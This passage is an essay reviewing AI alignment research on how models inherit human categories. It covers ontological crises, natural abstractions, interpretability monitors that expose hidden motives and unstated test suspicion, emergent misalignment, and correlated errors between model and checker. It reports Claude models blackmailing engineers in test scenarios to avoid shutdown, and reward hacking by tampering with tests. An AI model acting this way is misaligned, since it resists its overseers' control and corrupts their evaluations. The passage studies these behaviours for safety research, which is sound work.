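A different danger arises when a system replaces the category someone used to define its goal. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the system's model of what its environment contains. He describes an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

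Suppose an AI system manages a nature reserve and aims to raise the number of reptiles. The reserve has 500 snakes and lizards and 5,000 birds. The system then adopts cladistics, which does not recognise the traditional group of reptiles that excludes birds. It could keep counting only the snakes and lizards, as its owners intended. It could count birds as reptiles, which gives 5,500. Or it could conclude that "reptile" names no real group and that it has nothing to raise. If it counts birds, and removing 100 snakes would save 1,000 chicks, removing the snakes would serve its goal, because the total would rise by 900. The system would have made no mistake about biology, and it could not learn from the new classification which count its owners wanted.

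De Blanc points out that an agent whose programmers forbid it to change its categories would not be very powerful. It could never make the kind of correction that split jade into two minerals. He also rejects defining the goal by the agent's own sensor readings. Those readings keep their meaning whatever the agent believes about the world, but he objects that they are only a stand-in for the change people want, and that the agent may find a way to manipulate them.

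De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. A program searches for the matching between the two models that lets each best reproduce the other's predictions. In his test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions, wanted to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovered that there were five positions. The agent could see when it was at an end, so the program matched the old ends to the new ones, and the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

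The result is less clear in the middle of the corridor. The program matched the new third position to the old second and third positions with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the translated goal would have given full value to the new second position and about half value to the third. The programmers might not have wanted that, and the structure of the two corridors isn't enough to tell whether they would have. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models of the world.

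He had in mind agents whose programmers assign a numerical value to every state of the world. Language models receive instructions in words instead, which makes one solution easier. A model can learn the new classification and keep using the old word with people, as doctors do with "the common cold". A reserve manager built on such a model would probably know that its owners didn't mean birds, but it would still have to act on that knowledge.

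### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Ontological crises would be rarer if better science left most everyday categories in place. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason it might, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural ones, which a wide range of learning systems would also learn.

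The hypothesis has three parts. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Third, many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth illustrates the short summary with balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about where they started grows until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a learner gains nothing by remembering anything else. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the angle through which it has turned is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.

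If Wentworth is right, what a model inherits from text matters much less. A capable system would learn "tree" from the world even if nobody had ever written about trees. It would probably also separate nephrite from jadeite, whatever jewellers had written, because the two differ in density, which is easy to measure. Entrenched mistakes would then be a bigger problem for weak learners than for strong ones. Deeper knowledge also wouldn't usually destroy a good category. Wentworth notes that when people looked at wood under a microscope and saw cells, they didn't decide that the things they had called trees were something else.

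One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. This commenter accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that they are unique, and the safety argument gets much easier only if they are. Another thought that the meaning of "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas the meaning of "justice" also depends on social instincts that humans evolved over a long time. This is a serious problem because the instructions that matter most for safety use words like "harm" and "consent".

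Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions differ enough from one another for a rough indication to pick out a single one, which would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. But a category of reptiles that includes birds is similar to one that excludes them, and zoologists and zookeepers have good uses for both.

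In 2021 Wentworth said that researchers lacked the tools to test the hypothesis. A 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*, formally proved several of his theoretical results but criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Similarities between today's models are weak evidence either way, because nearly all of them learn from text and pictures that people made.

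### Experiments on human-like similarity

Sucholutsky and Griffiths give a mathematical reason why a shared sense of similarity should help a learner. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog or a chair?", and the learner interprets the answers using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a proportion *ε* of such comparisons, the minimum number of answers the learner needs grows by a factor of

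1 / (1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)).

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |
| 25% | 5.3 times as many |
| 40% | 34 times as many |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |

A learner that knows it disagrees with the teacher nine times out of ten can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that models very like people and models very unlike them will both learn quickly from a few examples, and that models in between will do worst.

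Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The five most human-like models learned new classes of object from a few examples much better than models of average human-likeness, and the least human-like also tended to beat the average ones. Tests on unusual pictures showed the same pattern:

| Pictures | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
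|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% correct | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Two other measures of similarity gave the same order with smaller gaps. The results fit the predicted curve but don't confirm the explanation. Under the theory, recovery should occur only when a model's judgments differ from people's on more than half of the comparisons, and even the bottom five of the 491 models may well match people on more than half.

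Human-likeness is therefore not necessary for good performance, and it does not always help. The link between human-likeness and learning from few examples was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures on which Sucholutsky and Griffiths had measured similarity. They also name protein folding and drug design as fields where human ways of representing a problem may be useless. In such fields, a developer who insists on human categories may have to accept worse predictions to get a system that people can understand.

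Comparing existing models can't show that human-likeness caused the better results, so it helps to change a model and test it again. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They trained a teacher model to imitate how people pick the odd one out of three pictures. The teacher then picked the odd one out in many new triplets, and the researchers trained several other image models on its choices.

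The training helped most with broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and plants. In these triplets, the models chose the same odd one out as most people 36 to 57 per cent of the time before the training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 33 per cent. One original model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colour, texture or background, and the training moved them towards other animals. When the models had to learn each class from a single labelled picture, results improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on the photographs that fool most models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

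Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how long people took to answer and how uncertain each model was. On the broad distinctions, the correlation between the two was at most 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after it. The retrained models were more often unsure on questions that people answered slowly, so a person could better predict where a model might be wrong and which answers to check.

The original models are also slight evidence against Wentworth, because models trained for different tasks arranged the same pictures quite differently until the researchers gave them human judgments. Greater scale and training on text did not remove the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as, or slightly better than, the better original models.

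These experiments measured performance on tasks for which people had decided the right answers. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested something closer to safety. The researchers asked people to score short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. A simulated agent then had to learn the scores by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 50 and received a slightly noisy version of the human score. The researchers counted how often it chose an action that people had scored below 50.

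The researchers gave each agent a fixed measure of similarity taken from a language model. Agents whose measure was closer to people's judgments of similarity chose fewer harmful actions while learning and judged unfamiliar actions better.

A simplified formula from the paper shows why. Suppose a household robot has received scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two actions. If *p* is the similarity between those actions and *c* is the similarity of a new action to each of them, the robot's estimate for the new action is

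*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

Suppose the robot has stolen sweets and a toy, and each theft scored −3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The two thefts have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. A person who rates taking money from a purse as 0.7 similar to each theft would expect it to score −2.8. A robot that rates the similarity at 0.1 would expect −0.4 and might well try it.

Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. Their design also doesn't test whether a system uses the categories it represents, because the simulated agents could generalise only through the similarities they were given. Language models can represent a category without being guided by it, just as they can recognise a revised medical guideline and fail to apply it.

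### Putting internal states into words

Researchers can test whether a category guides a model by looking for it inside the model, changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Looking inside is also useful because a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what led to its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could get worse as the technology develops.

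At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into components from a dictionary it has learned, and people must then work out what each component means. A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English instead of that dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such autoencoders from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Their versions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation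 and 1 means a perfect match.

They also tested whether a state described in this way affects what the model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude had written the second line, the text describing its state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's state strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, but it shows that the state the text described with the word "rabbit" affected what Claude wrote.

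The method can also reveal things a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive, which led it to do odd things such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read the explanations, and in less than 3 per cent when it couldn't. In a separate test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, 16 per cent of the time the explanations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. People can notice that suspicion in the explanations because "being tested" is a human category, which they share with the model.

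The explanations contain errors, such as when they name a particular king though the original text mentioned only his dynasty. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued with the standard method, explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. A modified method kept the usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, but found that extended training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

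According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team used to focus on the long-term goal of understanding networks fully by breaking them into components. Over the past year it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching problems that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less in future. In May 2026, Anthropic said that natural language autoencoders took too much computation to read an entire long transcript or to monitor training at large scale, because they write hundreds of tokens about every activation.

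They may also miss a lot. According to RSS Parrot's relay of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, a July 2026 Anthropic paper found that Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. Researchers continue to improve other ways of reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) did in *Circuits Updates*.

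Goodman's riddle applies to the translations as well. If both copies of the model used "green" to mean grue, translating the activation into text and back would still reproduce it perfectly. This is unlikely for familiar words, because the copies are first trained on ordinary English summaries and a penalty discourages them from drifting into a private code. But accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that a word has its usual meaning. To check "confidential" in the email agent, a researcher could change the word to "public" in the explanation and see what the agent then releases. If it sends out payroll files but still holds back the drawings, the state behind the word covers a different class of documents from the one the company meant.

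## The case that inherited categories make AI less safe

An email agent is safer if it shares its company's idea of a confidential document. But a model that learns this category from text also learns others, including ones that reflect what people expect of machines, which vices they think go together and which creatures they think deserve protection. Some of these categories could make the model more dangerous, and people who share them may not notice the danger.

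### What people write about AI

In many stories about intelligent machines, the machine turns on its makers. A model trained on enough of these stories may treat AI systems as a kind whose members deceive people. Predicting an emerald's colour doesn't change it, but a model playing an AI assistant acts on its own prediction of what an assistant would do, so it may deceive people too. Researchers call this possible result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

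In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by building four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text without the documents about AI, which were about 9 per cent of the total. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of invented documents to the ordinary text. In these documents, AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

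Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without documents about AI | 31% | 22% |
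| With added stories of bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary human writing about AI does harm, since removing it improved the model's choices. Adding more writing about bad AIs made little difference, perhaps because the web already had plenty. After identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on writing about good AIs. But the model trained on extra writing about bad AIs also then behaved better than the ordinary one, which simple imitation doesn't explain.

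These were multiple-choice questions put to small models. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, and then trained it to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good-AI and bad-AI documents still pushed the model in opposite directions, but less strongly. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the two versions of the model showed no consistent difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad-AI documents did better. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and left out safety training, so including such text throughout training might have a larger effect.

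In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers blame gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat rather than tasks where the model acts by itself. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned to expect of an AI, mostly from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

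Good stories helped, but that doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. A forum post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, offers two other explanations. The model might have learned from stories about human blackmailers and acted like a disgruntled employee, or later training might have given it a weak drive for power. Enough good stories could counteract either influence. If the first explanation is right, the model did inherit a harmful pattern from people, but the pattern wasn't about AI.

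AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, doubts that any of this matters much. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude does not behave like the Terminator. This argument fits OpenAI's results, but it is less reassuring about situations that post-training never covered, and Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from such a gap.

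### From insecure code to a bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. It did so in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

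As in Goodman's riddle, the 6,000 examples fit both "writes insecure code" and "harms people when it can", and the model projected something closer to the second. This is probably because it had learned from human text what sort of person knowingly gives a beginner unsafe code. A teacher who does so for a lesson is a different sort of person, which would explain why the security course made such a difference.

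Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained to give bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. To see what had changed inside such models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They found a component they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

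Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model with 14 billion weights before giving it any bad training. The model read identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and Nadaf recorded the difference in its internal state, which was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this difference during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, but it also interfered with learning the bad advice. Adding the difference to the model before any bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

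So the grouping existed before the model was trained on the bad examples. It is less certain that the grouping came from human text, because Nadaf's model had already been through post-training. Nadaf also did not reproduce the effect of the security course in the model's answers. The fine-tuned models gave few misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave slightly more.

Grouping bad traits together is sometimes reasonable, since someone who sabotages strangers' software may well be untrustworthy in other ways. It is more clearly a mistake in a case from *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), where one of the misaligned models is a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned only on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Odd taste harms nobody, so a model that generalizes from it to bad conduct is using a grouping that few people would explicitly defend.

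There is another explanation for the spread. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a broad change is easier for training to find than a narrow one. This could still be because pretraining had already tied the traits together. The bad character is also not entirely uniform. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some of these models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

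Developers can also use the same tendency for good. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements well beyond the subjects they had trained on. A model that didn't group traits as people do might not have generalized so broadly from either the insecure code or the beneficial traits.

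### Mistakes that the checker shares

A doctor who had learned the race-adjusted kidney equation would have seen nothing wrong with GPT-4's estimates. Human overseers can catch a model's mistakes only if they don't make the same ones. Suppose a model and a checker each get 100 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions, and the checker will catch about 90 of the model's errors. If they have learned the same faulty categories, they might both be wrong on 60, and the checker will catch only 40, even though both are as accurate as before.

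Most measurements so far compare models with one another, which matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend.

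*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) separates shared errors that show up as contradictions from those that don't. If both models accept a false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so nobody has a reason to check them again. Reading the models' activations instead of their answers did not help, because the resulting errors were at least as correlated and were harder to detect.

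People might still catch what a second model misses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concedes that human experts working independently often make the same mistakes as one another, but argues that they fail differently from models because they learn by a different process, from different data and for different purposes. For example, altered pictures that reliably fool neural networks affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look.

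This is good evidence about pictures, but it is weaker for categories that a language model learned from human writing, because the model and its overseer may have learned them from the same textbooks. The possibility of shared mistakes also conflicts with the argument that shared categories make a system predictable, since neither an overseer nor a model that classifies things as she does will hesitate over a case they both get wrong. Making a model more human-like may therefore help her with the doubtful cases while hiding some of the worst ones.

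### When model output joins the record

People now read, copy and publish a lot of text written by models, and developers train new models on some of it. A mistaken category could therefore become more entrenched as models keep using it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when this could trap a whole population in a false belief. In its mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same quantity. Each takes her own slightly inaccurate measurements and tells an AI system what she believes. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. She then passes her inflated confidence back to the system.

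The outcome depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the system gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. The population settles on a false value, with a probability of 1, if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise it reaches the truth.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Each trip round the loop then cuts the weight of old evidence to a quarter, so it soon stops mattering. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. After five trips, an early measurement counts about a thousand times as much as it did when new (4⁵ = 1,024), so fresh measurements can hardly correct it. The early measurement gains influence from its age, regardless of its accuracy, as a predicate does from its record of past projections.

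Real people check facts, argue with one another and can learn that a chatbot is repeating what people have told it, but the model leaves all of this out. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 simulated people consulted an authority that summarised their views. Opinion converged near one extreme on all four topics, but the same language model played both the people and the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that language model's tendencies.

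Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards on each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures showed less variety after such switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

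Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else may have changed on those dates. A narrower range of concepts also isn't the same as a stronger attachment to false ones.

Later studies have tested parts of the loop separately. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which models made people's writing more alike and influenced the opinions they expressed. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) found that the effect on beliefs depended on the purpose of the conversation. Undirected discussion with a model made people about 17 percentage points more likely to strengthen their existing beliefs. In conversations meant to change a mistaken belief, beliefs moved by about 49 points on the study's scale, without that strengthening effect.

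Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained models on their own output for ten rounds. Dividing the original text among several models preserved performance better in the long run than giving it all to one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) also finds, in a mathematical model, that writing stays more varied if each writer has a personalised assistant. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalisation is a cure, since it could put each user in a smaller echo chamber.

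The loop strengthens whatever categories a model uses, including corrected ones. New medical guidelines seem to reach models slowly because few writers have repeated them yet. A popular model that applied a new guideline properly could spread it in weeks. The loop is more dangerous when nobody has corrected a category, or when only a minority wants to change it.

### Who deserves protection

Moral categories are often in that position. In 1800 the law in many countries treated some human beings as property, and a model trained on the writing of the time would have learned this as an ordinary way of sorting people. It would have learned the abolitionists' arguments too, but as a minority view. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that training a model to predict the next token favours common patterns over unusual ones. If most people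 had consulted such a model about right and wrong, it might have delayed abolition.

Losing variety in how people group things could do more damage in ethics than in mineralogy. Physicists could settle the dispute between two formulas for momentum by measuring a fast particle, but no instrument measures whether a creature deserves protection. People revise moral categories partly by listening to others whose groupings seem eccentric at the time.

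Animals are the obvious test today, because people disagree about how far protection should extend. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tests models on 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals, more than half of them about animals that people eat. It asks separately whether each statement is speciesist and whether it is morally wrong, since a model may recognise the prejudice without condemning it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites evidence that models may be more biased against animals than humans are when making implicit trade-offs between humans and animals.

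Post-training can evidently change an inherited moral category, though. AI Futures Project observes that Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about it. But then a few companies choose what replaces the inherited category, and the same feedback could entrench their choice.

It would also be unsafe to let a model redraw these boundaries by itself. The reserve manager that started counting birds as reptiles made no scientific error but still put the snakes at risk. A system that revised "person" just as freely would be far more dangerous, even if it had an argument for the change. This is a reason to leave the decision with people, while making sure that the models they consult still give them the unpopular arguments.

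### Better text and active revision

Developers could address these faults without making models think in less human ways, by improving the text that models learn from and deliberately correcting bad groupings. The experiments on stories about AI partly support this. Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding good examples than by deleting bad ones, as we might expect if a learner needs a better category to replace a bad one.

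Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour also seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant declined to do something unethical, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into about 10 per cent of documents from the start of pretraining. Their small models then made better choices in dilemmas unlike any in the reflections. Adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining did not have this effect, although Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones.

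Corrections made this way can be fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77 per cent on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the 77 per cent may partly reflect assumptions shared by the documents and the grading.

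In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning merchant ships fairly. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

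A careful reasoner might have changed course too, because only those 164 examples showed which motive was wanted. The result suggests that a few clear cases can be enough to displace an inherited category, which is encouraging if the category is bad but worrying if developers were relying on it.

The most direct attempt to revise a bad grouping concerned reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, as if cheating and other bad behavior belonged to the same category. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-weight model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment.

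Developers have had more success with inoculation prompting, which supplies an innocent explanation for the bad examples during training. Betley and colleagues' security-course framing worked in much the same way. In both cases the model learns from the same conduct, but it is no longer evidence of a bad character. A less human model might not need the explanation, but might also fail to understand it.
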